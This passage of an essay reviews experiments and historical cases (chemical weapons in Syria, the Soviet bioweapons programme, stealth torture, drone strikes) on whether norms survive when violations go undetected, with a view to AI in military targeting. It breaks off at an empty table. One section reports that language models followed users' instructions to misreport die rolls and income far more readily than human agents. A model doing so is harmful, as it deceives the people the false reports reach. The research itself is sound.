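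In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) gave players unreliable information about what others had contributed. They had 192 people in Bonn, mostly students, play ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Players received 20 tokens a round and could contribute to a shared fund, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token in it. They then saw a figure for each other member's contribution. Depending on the version, this figure was correct always, 90% of the time or half the time, and was otherwise a random number. Players could then spend one token to take three from someone else. The table also covers two versions without punishment, one of them from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory. In the last column, 100% means that everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 0% means that nobody contributed or punished.

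| Accuracy of the figures | Punishment allowed | Average contribution, out of 20 | How often players punished when they could | Possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 56% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 46% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 10% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | 44% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | – | 46% |

Players punished twice as often when half the figures were wrong, although each punishment was slightly milder. Grechenig and colleagues had expected players to hold back when the evidence was poor. For each point of punishment they received, people who had given less than the average then gave about 0.7 tokens more, while those who had given at least the average gave about 0.5 tokens less. These reactions did not differ clearly between the versions, so wrongful punishment discouraged contributors even when they could have attributed it to an honest mistake.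 With half the figures wrong, groups that could punish ended up much poorer than groups that could not.

Unreliable information did no measurable harm by itself. Without punishment, players contributed about as much when half the figures were wrong as when all were right, although these groups also had less cooperation to lose. The harm came from players punishing violations they thought they saw. Even a small error rate reduced the gains over time. In the last five rounds, groups with perfect information achieved 69% of the possible gains, compared with 44% for groups whose figures were 90% accurate.

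In that experiment, a wrong figure could make a selfish player look generous or a generous one look selfish. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied only false alarms. In their experiment, 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three, and each contributed either all or none of 20 tokens. The public record always showed refusals correctly, but in the noisy versions it showed 10% of contributions as refusals. Regular punishment took three tokens from the target for each token the punisher spent. Severe punishment took six, with no upper limit on the target's losses in a round.

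| Punishment | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, 10% false alarms | Earnings per round, accurate record | Earnings per round, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Severe | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With false alarms, players used regular punishment more than twice as much and kept using it until the end. They earned less than players who could not punish at all, though this difference is significant only in the regression analysis, not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Severe punishment restored most of the cooperation, but each mistake was so costly that earnings were only about as high as with no punishment. Harsher reputational penalties for violations might have a similar drawback if accusations about AI use are often wrong.

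Unlike the participants in Bonn, these players could see when their record was wrong. After an undeserved punishment, those with a wrong record were less discouraged than other contributors, but they still became less likely to contribute in the next round. Showing an accused party the evidence may therefore reduce the effect of a mistake without eliminating it.

Cooperation also depends on who decides on punishment. In Ambrus and Greiner (2015), *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, a group could punish a member only by majority vote. Cooperation and earnings were higher than when individuals punished on their own, even when the record of contributions was noisy, mainly because fewer contributors were punished. In Fischer et al. (2016), *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, giving one person sole power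 to punish stopped the punishment of cooperative players but did not increase cooperation.

Outsiders may also weigh evidence more carefully than group members do when deciding whether to punish. In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, one participant could take money from another, and a third, who decided whether to punish, paid attention to the quality of the evidence. Potential takers responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size, which suggests that improving observability may deter more than raising the penalty. But severity made a large difference in Ambrus and Greiner's games, which is a reason for caution. Threats that are rarely carried out seem to do little in any case. Sousa (2010) found that sanctions could not promote cooperation in a public goods game when enforcement was unlikely.

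### Excuses that people give themselves

A violator may also want to avoid knowing exactly what it has done. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested this with a "dictator game", in which one player decides what both receive. The dictator could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or choose $5 for each of them. When the payoffs were clear, 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, dictators knew only their own payoffs. The option that paid them $6 gave the stranger either $1 or $5, with equal probability, and they could find out which by clicking a button at no charge. But 44% chose not to look. When the two players' interests conflicted, only 37% of dictators chose the fair option, compared with 75% of those who had looked and found the conflict. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either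 to others or to themselves.

Some dictators might simply not have bothered to click. In their comment on the experiment, Larson and Capra (2009) replaced the button with two paper folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. They also kept even the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. Although nobody could ever identify them, 78% of dictators chose fairly when they knew what their choice did to the stranger. That share fell to 22% among dictators whose interests conflicted with the stranger's when they could avoid finding out. Only 27 people made decisions, so these percentages are rough, but they fit the original result closely.

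Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, offers the less cynical reading that some people may sincerely believe fairness requires less of them when they are uncertain about the consequences. The practical result could be much the same when people use AI. An officer who approves a recommended target without opening the file does not know whether the recommendation was sound, and may feel less responsible than one who read the file and saw the doubts in it.

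Secrecy seems to have had a smaller effect in an experiment that Spiekermann describes. Ockenfels and Werner recruited 701 members of the public through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt* and asked how they would share either €1,000 or €3,000 with a recipient. When the recipient would not learn which sum it was, 7.6% of participants gave exactly €500 out of the €3,000, apparently to look as if they were splitting €1,000 equally. When the recipient would learn the sum, 2.6% did so.

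Excuses also matter less in some kinds of relationship. In *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2014) gave participants an excuse for not returning a favour and found that it had no effect, although the same kind of excuse had greatly reduced giving in dictator games. They conclude that concern for one's image is not a main reason why people reciprocate, but players in a later trust game did choose more selfishly when they had an excuse. If van der Weele and colleagues are right, two rivals might be more likely to follow a norm in secret when they see it as an exchange of restraint than when it protects people who can offer nothing in return, such as civilians near a target.

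### Telling a machine to do it

Software can provide an excuse of its own, because someone can ask for a result without saying how to get it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people report ten die rolls, which they saw in private. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so lying paid. Some reported the rolls themselves and others instructed a machine to do it. The instructions took one of three forms:

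- Rules: the participant stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- Training examples: the participant chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from. One set was honest, one sometimes exaggerated, and one always reported a six.
- A goal: the participant set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with training examples and 15% with the goal dial, although the rewards for lying were the same throughout. Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by the moral cost of dishonesty, the m in the earlier inequality. Someone who writes "if the roll is a two, report a six" is plainly telling the machine to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to specify how the machine should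 achieve it.

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who did were about as dishonest as before. About half delegated whatever the interface, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when the instructions could be vague. People took advantage of vague instructions when they were available, but did not seem to delegate in order to use them.

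Vague interfaces seem to affect cheating more than whether the agent is a machine or a person. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked people for it about as often as they asked machines. In a later experiment on reporting income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for people.

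When told to cheat fully, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. Language models obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones, so the exact rates are out of date. A general reminder about honesty reduced the models' obedience, but an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the user's instructions, reduced it most.

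If these results carry over to armed forces and companies, replacing people with software would remove some of the subordinates who might refuse an order and could later describe it. But Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. For example, a dial setting may stay in a file, while a spoken hint to a colleague leaves no record. The file makes AI's role easier to establish only if someone keeps it and lets outsiders read it.

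### Learning what others do

Popitz feared that people would stop respecting a norm once they knew how many others broke it. This is hard to test because news of unpunished violations also tells people that they are unlikely to be caught. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, separated the two effects by removing any threat of punishment. Their 466 participants threw a die and received money according to the number they reported. Since lying was already safe, learning about other people's lies could only make participants less willing to be honest when others were not. Norm violations can spread this way even when the risk of punishment stays the same, which supports Popitz and the pessimism mechanism that Carnegie and Carson describe.

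Exposure could also help a norm by showing people how many others follow it. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2020), in *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, found that this depends on who the others are. Participants who knew of no connection to their peers copied the violations they saw but not the good behaviour, so compliance quickly declined. Participants who knew they were socially close to their peers copied both, and the decline stopped. Reports that an ally checks its targets carefully might therefore encourage restraint more than the same reports about a distant country. This is a guess, because it applies a finding about individuals to governments, and rivals also have strategic reasons to respond to each other.

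### What people say and what they believe

Surveys regularly ask citizens whether they would support using a forbidden weapon. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) argue in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* that the answers can exaggerate a norm's strength, because some people, whom they call "insincere norm-holders", privately favour using the weapon but are afraid to say so. A direct question cannot distinguish these people from sincere opponents.

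A list experiment gets around this by never asking anyone for their view on the sensitive question alone. Researchers divide respondents into two groups at random. One group sees a list of, say, four unrelated policies and states how many it supports, without naming them. The other sees the same four policies plus the sensitive one. Because chance alone decides who gets which list, the two groups should support the four ordinary policies equally often, and any difference in their averages comes from the fifth:

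share who support the sensitive policy = average number on the long list − average number on the short list

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the averages are 2.2 and 1.9. Then about 30% of people support the sensitive policy. If only 17% say so when asked directly, about 13% are hiding their view.

The method shows how many people hide their view but not who they are, and someone who supports all five policies, or none, still reveals their opinions. It also assumes that adding the fifth policy does not change how people count the other four. The estimates are imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their answers, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

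Across three list experiments, Blair and colleagues found that between 10% and 17% of Americans misstated their views on chemical weapons when asked directly. These figures don't measure total support for an attack, because they exclude people who openly say they would support one.

Insincere supporters weaken a norm when nobody can observe violations, because they comply for fear of disapproval and a hidden violation attracts none. The result for chemical weapons is fairly reassuring because most people did not hide their views, even though the norm against these weapons is among the strongest. Assuming the same proportion for AI targeting would be risky. Where a norm is new and disapproval is mild, people may have less reason to hide their views, but fewer may sincerely support the norm.

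Insincere supporters of a norm may still condemn violations in public, as Groeber and Rauhut pointed out, or vote against a leader whose violation comes to light. Their support therefore increases how much an exposed violation damages the violator's reputation, but does little to prevent a secret one.

### From students and voters to states and armed forces

Grechenig and colleagues think their results apply to international law, where states punish one another at their own expense and often on poor evidence. They give the Iraq war as an example and recommend high standards of proof, even if this sometimes means no sanctions. That advice is awkward for norms on AI use, because if outsiders can hardly ever prove what software did, a high standard of proof protects the innocent but lets almost every violator escape punishment.

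Players in these games also could not get a bad name, as governments can. In Bonn, the researchers gave players new labels every round so that nobody could recognise anyone else, and Ambrus and Greiner likewise showed players' records in random order. The experiments therefore show what happens when people impose fines on doubtful evidence, but reveal much less about damage to reputation. Governments know whom they are dealing with, remember past conduct, and can ask for an explanation or send investigators before they react, which should make wrongful punishment less common than in the laboratory. But they also have rivalries that the students did not, and may welcome a doubtful accusation against an enemy.

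Honesty experiments have some support outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which behaviour in die-roll tasks predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. But these are private temptations with small stakes, whereas an officer works under orders, with legal advisers and colleagues nearby, and may face a court martial. An officer may also be tired, frightened and under pressure to approve targets quickly, and die-roll tasks do not reproduce those conditions.

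Surveys of voters have a different limitation, because voters do not choose targets or order attacks. Their opinions affect a government mainly through the backlash it expects if the public finds out. Blair and colleagues also explored nuclear weapons and the behaviour of elites in an extension of their study. Researchers could use a list experiment to ask officers about approving a machine's recommendations without reading them.

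The effect of vague instructions may carry over to other settings more easily than the exact rates of cheating, because it depends on how people give orders to software rather than on the small sums at stake. For example, a commander who tells a system to find more targets each day does not have to tell it to accept weaker evidence.

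## The record of earlier norms: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, torture and targeted killing

The historical cases involve far higher stakes than a die roll. Some norms seem to have held even where violations stayed hidden, and others seem to have failed even where outsiders caught the violators. Exposure may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for a norm to hold, but every case also has at least one other explanation.

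### Nuclear weapons: nothing to compare

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none could have done so in secret. We can't tell from this record how much the certainty of exposure contributed to the restraint, because every leader since Nagasaki has expected the world to find out, and there are no leaders who expected secrecy to compare them with.

The closest case to an exception is a possible nuclear test in September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, of the kind a nuclear explosion produces. A panel of scientists convened by the White House thought the flash probably had another cause. Many analysts have since suspected an Israeli test, but no government has admitted to one. If those analysts are right, Israel broke the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere and faced almost no consequences. But a small explosion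 over empty ocean is much easier to deny than an attack on people.

In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) distinguish five explanations for the absence of nuclear war. They think other researchers too often reduce these to a contest between self-interest and morality. They compare what each explanation implies for small, accurate nuclear weapons. The last column of the table extends their scheme to a leader who expects to stay hidden, a situation they do not discuss.

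| Mechanism | Why leaders hold back | Effect of small, accurate weapons | Would it restrain a leader who expected to stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Retaliation would be catastrophic | Use may become more likely | Hardly, since the victim would not know whom to strike |
| Credibility | The other side's threat to use nuclear weapons is believable | Use may become less likely | Hardly, for the same reason |
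| Taboo | Nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves | No change | Yes, if the leader believes it; no, if the leader only fears the public |
| Protection of civilians | Too many civilians would die | Use may become more likely | Yes, if the leader cares about the deaths |
| Contestation | Other moral claims, such as self-defence, have not won the argument | Either | Unclear, since a secret act needs no public defence |

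The mechanisms differ most clearly when technology changes. By one estimate that Goddard and Larkin cite, an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with the older Minuteman III missile, but might kill as few as 700 with low-yield precision weapons. A leader who objects only to mass civilian deaths would have much less reason to refuse the second attack. Under contestation, people are subject to several norms at once and argue about which applies, so advocates of precise weapons can use their opponents' language to present the new weapon as the humane choice. Advocates of AI targeting could make the same argument.

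Surveys have not settled which mechanism matters most. In one experiment about a nuclear strike on al-Qaeda, researchers found little sign that moral norms restrained the American public. Other researchers repeated the experiment with information about law and ethics and found a considerable effect. In another survey, Russians rejected even a demonstration nuclear explosion over an unpopulated area, which suggests a taboo separate from concern about casualties.

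Some evidence suggests that leaders considered who would be watching. Goddard and Larkin recount that worries about public reaction at home and abroad helped restrain President Eisenhower in Korea, and that officials who played Cold War wargames feared a reputation as warmongers. These worries are consistent with the reputational cost in the formal models.

### Chemical weapons: known attacks and weak penalties

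Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents during the war of 1980 to 1988. UN specialists confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iran, and in 1986 the Security Council named Iraqi forces in a statement but imposed no sanctions. When Iraq gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 and killed thousands of people, American officials suggested that Iran shared the blame. Detection and attribution had both succeeded, but they were not enough to get Iraq punished, because the governments best placed to do so did not want Iran to win the war.

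On a more favourable reading, exposure worked slowly. In 1985 a group of mostly Western governments began to coordinate export controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, largely because of Iraq's attacks. The attacks also gave urgency to the talks that produced the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. But the end of the Cold War also made that treaty easier to conclude, so it is hard to say how much exposure contributed.

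The first standing effort to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks was a response to attacks in Syria. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, but chemical attacks continued, often with chlorine. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, sent a fact-finding mission. At that time the OPCW could say only whether an attack had taken place, not who was behind it, according to Arab News' *Syrian air force behind chemical attacks, investigation team finds*.

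In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to fill that gap. It investigated incidents in which the fact-finding mission had already found chemical use likely. Its investigators gathered testimony, images and technical evidence, tested rival accounts of each incident, and told the Council who was responsible when they thought the evidence was strong enough. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that the mechanism held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017 and repeated use of chlorine, and Islamic State for using mustard gas. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the findings against the government and vetoed an extension of the mandate, so the mechanism closed in November 2017.

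Supporters of attribution then turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its member states decided, over Russian and Syrian opposition, to have the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. One example of the team's work is its fifth report, published in January (OPCW, 2026), on an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016.

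The investigators started from the fact-finding mission's conclusion that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon. They then considered four possibilities: someone had released a chemical on the ground and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack to blame the government; someone had planted an empty cylinder and filmed people pretending to be ill; the chemical had arrived by air; or it had arrived in some other way. For each, they also asked whether commanders had organised the operation or a rogue unit had acted alone.

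To choose between these accounts, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. The cylinder had been in OPCW custody since April 2017, and laboratories looked for traces of chlorine in its corrosion, paint and brass valve. An outside specialist compared ways the cylinder could have reached the spot, using more than 40,000 simulated trajectories. The investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped the cylinder between 19:00 and 19:40, and that the gas injured 35 people they could name and affected dozens more. Their standard was "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial.

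Syria's government had denied everything and argued that gassing an open valley would have made no military sense. It also refused the team entry. That changed only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities handed over documents in September 2025. By then the attack was almost nine years old. Earlier findings had also come late:

| Attack | Weapon | Responsible, according to the team | Date of finding | Delay |
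|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2021 | 3 years |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2023 | Almost 5 years |
| Marea, September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | February 2024 | Over 8 years |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2026 | Over 9 years |

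The investigators had physical evidence that an inquiry into AI use would probably lack. SNHR, a Syrian human rights network, notes that both attribution bodies had identified the stabiliser hexamine in the government's sarin. It treats a later discovery of hexamine as part of the evidence that Syria had systematically concealed its chemical weapons programme.

The heaviest penalties came before these findings. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within days of the sarin attack of April 2017, and struck again with Britain and France a week after the Douma attack. All three governments relied on their own intelligence and on public evidence. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after the team's first two reports. French judges have issued a warrant for Assad's arrest, but he lives in Russia.

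The team cannot convict anyone or formally declare a state in breach of the convention. It passes its findings to the organisation's members, the UN and a body that prepares criminal cases. The published versions withhold suspects' names. In a letter on developments up to late December 2025, the United Nations Secretary-General was still asking the Security Council to unite so that perpetrators would face consequences.

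Attribution may have done more than document the attacks. The Syrian government kept denying them and did not claim a right to gas its opponents, and few other states followed its example. Perhaps the findings helped to prevent imitation, or perhaps most armies had no use for chlorine cylinders. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the cases, because we do not know which states would have imitated Syria if nobody had named it.

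Governments attributed several poisonings much faster. In March 2018 someone put Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, on the door handle of former Russian spy Sergei Skripal's house in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia within days, the OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity, and British police used camera footage and travel records to identify two Russian military intelligence officers. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. A woman later died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the operation.

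Those expulsions did not prevent another attack. In August 2020 a nerve agent from the same family nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian officials. In February 2026 five European governments announced that samples taken after Navalny's death in a Russian prison two years earlier contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American dart frogs. The governments held the Russian state responsible. Russia has denied involvement in all these cases.

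The simplest explanation is that Russia thought the killings were worth the expulsions and sanctions. Or it may have wanted potential defectors to know it was responsible, in which case exposure served its purpose. The frog toxin fits the second explanation less well, because an obscure substance that takes two years to come to light is a poor way to send a message. The killers may have learned to prefer poisons that fewer laboratories look for, but three incidents are too few to show a trend.

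### Biological weapons: a secret programme and a doubtful charge

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, which turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

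Outsiders nearly discovered the Soviet biological weapons program in 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. Outsiders knew about the deaths and roughly where they had happened but could not establish the cause, as with an air strike whose targeting software remains secret. Independent scientists could not work in the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 they showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

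People who had worked in the programme revealed its full extent. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to intelligence officers. The British and American governments raised his account privately with the Soviet leadership, much as an enforcer might in Carnegie and Carson's model, and negotiated visits to several sites. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. That same year Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account.

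The norm appears to have survived both the secret programme and its discovery. No government left the treaty in protest or announced that it would now build such weapons, and more than 180 states belong to it today. This suggests that most states can comply with a norm even when violations are not exposed. Popitz might add that ignorance helped, since for almost two decades few governments knew how extensively a superpower was cheating. The news also came from a successor government that disowned the programme, which may have damaged the norm less than the exposure of an unrepentant violator would have.

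The Biological Weapons Convention may have survived because many states lost little by giving up weapons that are slow and unpredictable. Iraq and South Africa still ran secret programmes in the 1980s, and the treaty did not restrain the Soviet Union while it expected its own programme to stay hidden. Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

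Secrecy also made compliance hard to recognise. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed it continued. He said he changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders shared the assumption, they would have seen their own cheating as a precaution. An army that suspects its rivals of handing decisions to software might see doing the same in a similar way.

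A false or unproven accusation can damage a norm too. In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos had described a "yellow rain" that fell from aircraft and made people ill, and an American laboratory reported toxins in a few samples. Other laboratories mostly failed to find them. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that yellow spots from the area contained large amounts of pollen and looked like the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate together in flight. A UN investigation reached no firm conclusion.

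The United States never withdrew the yellow rain charge, and some analysts still think that attacks took place, perhaps with other chemicals. Most scientists who have studied the samples accept that they were bee droppings. The accusation probably made it easier to dismiss American claims about Sverdlovsk in the same years, which turned out to be correct. Yellow rain was therefore worse than an isolated false alarm, because it gave a real violator a reply to a true accusation. Unlike in the laboratory games, a false alarm does not always lead to punishment of the innocent, since the Soviet Union suffered no lasting harm from the charge.

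### Torture: violations that move out of sight

Violators can also respond to scrutiny by changing their methods. *Modern Torture as a Civic Marker* (Rejali, 2002) studies "stealth torture", which uses techniques such as electric shocks and near-suffocation that leave few visible marks. It argues that these methods spread as an unintended result of human rights monitoring, because torturers had a reason to avoid leaving evidence once organisations such as Amnesty International began publishing it. It quotes an officer who halted a beating because "it will leave scars and we will get complaints from Amnesty International".

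In the United States, publicity ended one visible use of electricity on people but did not end the practice altogether. Police in Alabama used electric prods on civil rights marchers in 1963, and a government-supported study four years later judged the electric baton a failure because of the ill feeling it had caused. Police went back to wooden batons for crowd control. Rejali remarks that these may work less well but attract less attention. Later electric weapons such as stun guns and Tasers won acceptance, although they incapacitate the whole body. Rejali thinks this was partly because police often used them on drug users and members of minorities with little public sympathy, and rarely in front of a crowd.

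Stealth methods also make a victim's complaint easier to dismiss, because there is no scar to show. Officials can deny that anything took place, other citizens wonder whether the victim is exaggerating, and doctors who do not know which faint signs to look for will miss them.

Rejali's evidence consists mainly of examples, and other causes might explain the change. Stun weapons became cheap and widely available in the same decades, and some torturers may have preferred them for reasons unrelated to Amnesty. *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions* (Conrad, Hill and Moore, 2018) tested a related idea statistically, using a dataset of Amnesty's allegations that separates scarring from "clean" torture. It found more clean torture in countries with powerful courts, where leaders have reason to want deniability. It also found more scarring torture where elections were contested, perhaps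 because voters tolerate the abuse of people they fear.

Such a study is subject to the problem it investigates, because clean torture is harder for Amnesty to discover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police torture 100 people in ways that scar and 100 in ways that do not, and that Amnesty learns of 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its files then contain 60 scarring cases and 20 clean ones, so clean torture looks one third as common as scarring torture when the two are equally common. Conrad and colleagues used a model that assumes some torture goes unreported and lets the shortfall vary between countries and years. This helps, but nobody can check the model's estimates against cases that were never recorded.

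Scrutiny may still do more good than harm. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* notes that countries with effective courts commit fewer repressive abuses overall, even though those courts lead officials to hide torture rather than stop it completely. Some torturers will also give up when hiding it becomes too difficult. Yet torture can continue for years despite scrutiny from courts and newspapers. Between the early 1970s and 1991, detectives under the Chicago commander Jon Burge tortured more than a hundred people, most of them Black men, using methods that included electric shocks and suffocation. *Chicago Police Torture and the Limits of Human Rights Enforcement* finds that the forces sustaining such violence in the United States are similar to those in younger and poorer democracies.

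A similar displacement could occur with AI. If inspectors learned to recognise fully autonomous weapons, an army could keep a person at the console to approve every recommendation. The army would appear to comply with the norm, but that person might not exercise the judgment the norm was meant to protect.

### Targeted killing: the effects of half-secrecy

Unlike the violations in the cases so far, American drone strikes on suspected terrorists were neither hidden nor exposed. In 1976, after a Senate investigation headed by Frank Church had condemned CIA plots against foreign leaders, President Ford issued an executive order that banned assassination without defining it. According to *Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn 2018), US governments nevertheless treated the order for the next 25 years as a tight restriction, and perhaps a complete prohibition, on CIA operations to kill particular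 individuals. After September 2001 the Bush administration reinterpreted the order, and under Obama such killings became routine.

Banka and Quinn argue that "quasi-secrecy" helped the public to accept this change. They describe four stages:

1. The government secretly permits what it used to prohibit.
2. Credible reports appear in the press, and the government refuses to confirm or deny them.
3. Officials leak favourable details while the programme remains classified.
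4. If no strong opposition has formed, the government acknowledges the practice and releases selected facts and legal arguments.

The press reported the first strike, in Yemen in 2002, almost immediately. Obama's first press secretary later recalled that he had orders not to admit that the drone programme existed. CIA director Leon Panetta said publicly in 2009 that he could not discuss particulars but that the operations had been very precise. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, finally acknowledged the strikes without qualification in 2012. The government published casualty figures only in July 2016. They were much lower than outside estimates and drew little reaction.

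Officials could take credit for successful drone strikes, then cite secrecy when someone asked about dead civilians or the limits of their authority to kill. Opponents had no agreed facts to work from and no official who would argue with them on the record. By 2016 many people had been hearing about drones for years and may have assumed the debate was over. A 2012 poll put support for drone strikes at 83%, and a differently worded poll in 2013 put it at 65%. The Senate intelligence committee voted 13 to 2 to make the CIA report casualties, but the full Senate dropped the requirement.

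Exposure in this form seems to have worn down the norm. It gave people time to get used to the practice without anyone having to justify it in full. The closest parallel among the models is Popitz's warning about learning that violations are common, although here the public learned of one government's repeated conduct rather than of many violators.

Banka and Quinn do not think quasi-secrecy always works or is the only way to win acceptance, and they doubt that either administration planned it from the start. Foreign partners wanted their role concealed, for instance, and some officials sincerely favoured openness. It also helped that most strikes took place where few reporters could go. They suggest a comparison with the torture and extrajudicial detention of terrorism suspects, which the government found harder to make acceptable. Those practices also became partly public, so quasi-secrecy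 alone cannot explain the different outcome.

Other researchers doubt that the ban was ever so strong. The political scientist Luca Trenta finds that by 1986 the Reagan administration had already developed political and legal tools for killing terrorists and leaders who supported them, such as Libya's Muammar Qaddafi. If he is right, the change after 2001 was smaller than it looks, and secrecy had begun to weaken the norm much earlier. Drone strikes may also have been popular simply because Americans feared al-Qaeda and the strikes put no American pilots at risk. According to a study that Goddard and Larkin cite, precise drones themselves unsettled the norm against assassination, because advocates could present the killings as self-defence that spared civilians.

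Acceptance of targeted killing in the United States did not bring acceptance abroad. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA under Bush, said that hardly any other government agreed with the American legal reasoning. *Not completely the new normal* describes how Human Rights Watch tried, after Osama bin Laden's death in 2011, to stop targeted killing from becoming an international norm. Growing press coverage in 2011 and 2012 also pushed officials to defend the programme in public, so partial exposure brought some accountability even as it got people used to the practice. Governments that advertise the precision of their targeting software and classify everything else about it would be doing something similar.

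### Violations that never entered the record

These cases are an unrepresentative sample because all of them became known. Suppose that 20 of 100 violations were punished, and that historians know of 90% of those, because punishment attracts attention, but only 30% of the rest. They would find 18 punished violations and 24 unpunished ones, and conclude that about 43% of violations were punished when the true figure is 20%. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is plausible, and it makes norms look better enforced than they are.

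Undetected violations also make norms look better obeyed than they are. Without Pasechnik's defection and the Soviet collapse, historians might still believe that the Soviet Union complied with the Biological Weapons Convention, and other such programmes may have had no defector. Successful deterrence is hard to find too, because a government that considered a forbidden act and gave it up for fear of discovery rarely says so.

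The remaining sample is small, and its cases are not independent. American officials appear in nearly all of them as violators, accusers or enforcers, partly because the United States declassifies more documents and has a freer press than many other states. The responses to Iraq and Syria also depended heavily on alliances, and the violators ranged from a superpower to a city's police force. Five norms are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

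The cases are better at ruling out simple claims. Halabja alone refutes the idea that exposure guarantees punishment. The Soviet programme is weaker evidence against the idea that a norm needs exposure, because most members of the treaty may have been complying for their own reasons, and some may not have been complying at all.

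## AI in military targeting: what outsiders could learn

Armed forces have used AI to help find targets since at least 2017, mostly through decision-support systems that leave the formal decision to an officer. In the best-documented cases, outsiders soon knew that a strike had happened and who carried it out, but they learned about the software years later or only in part. Governments readily announce that AI supports a campaign, but they have rarely explained what it contributed to a particular strike that killed civilians.

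| Case | Detection and attribution | What outsiders learned about AI's role | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
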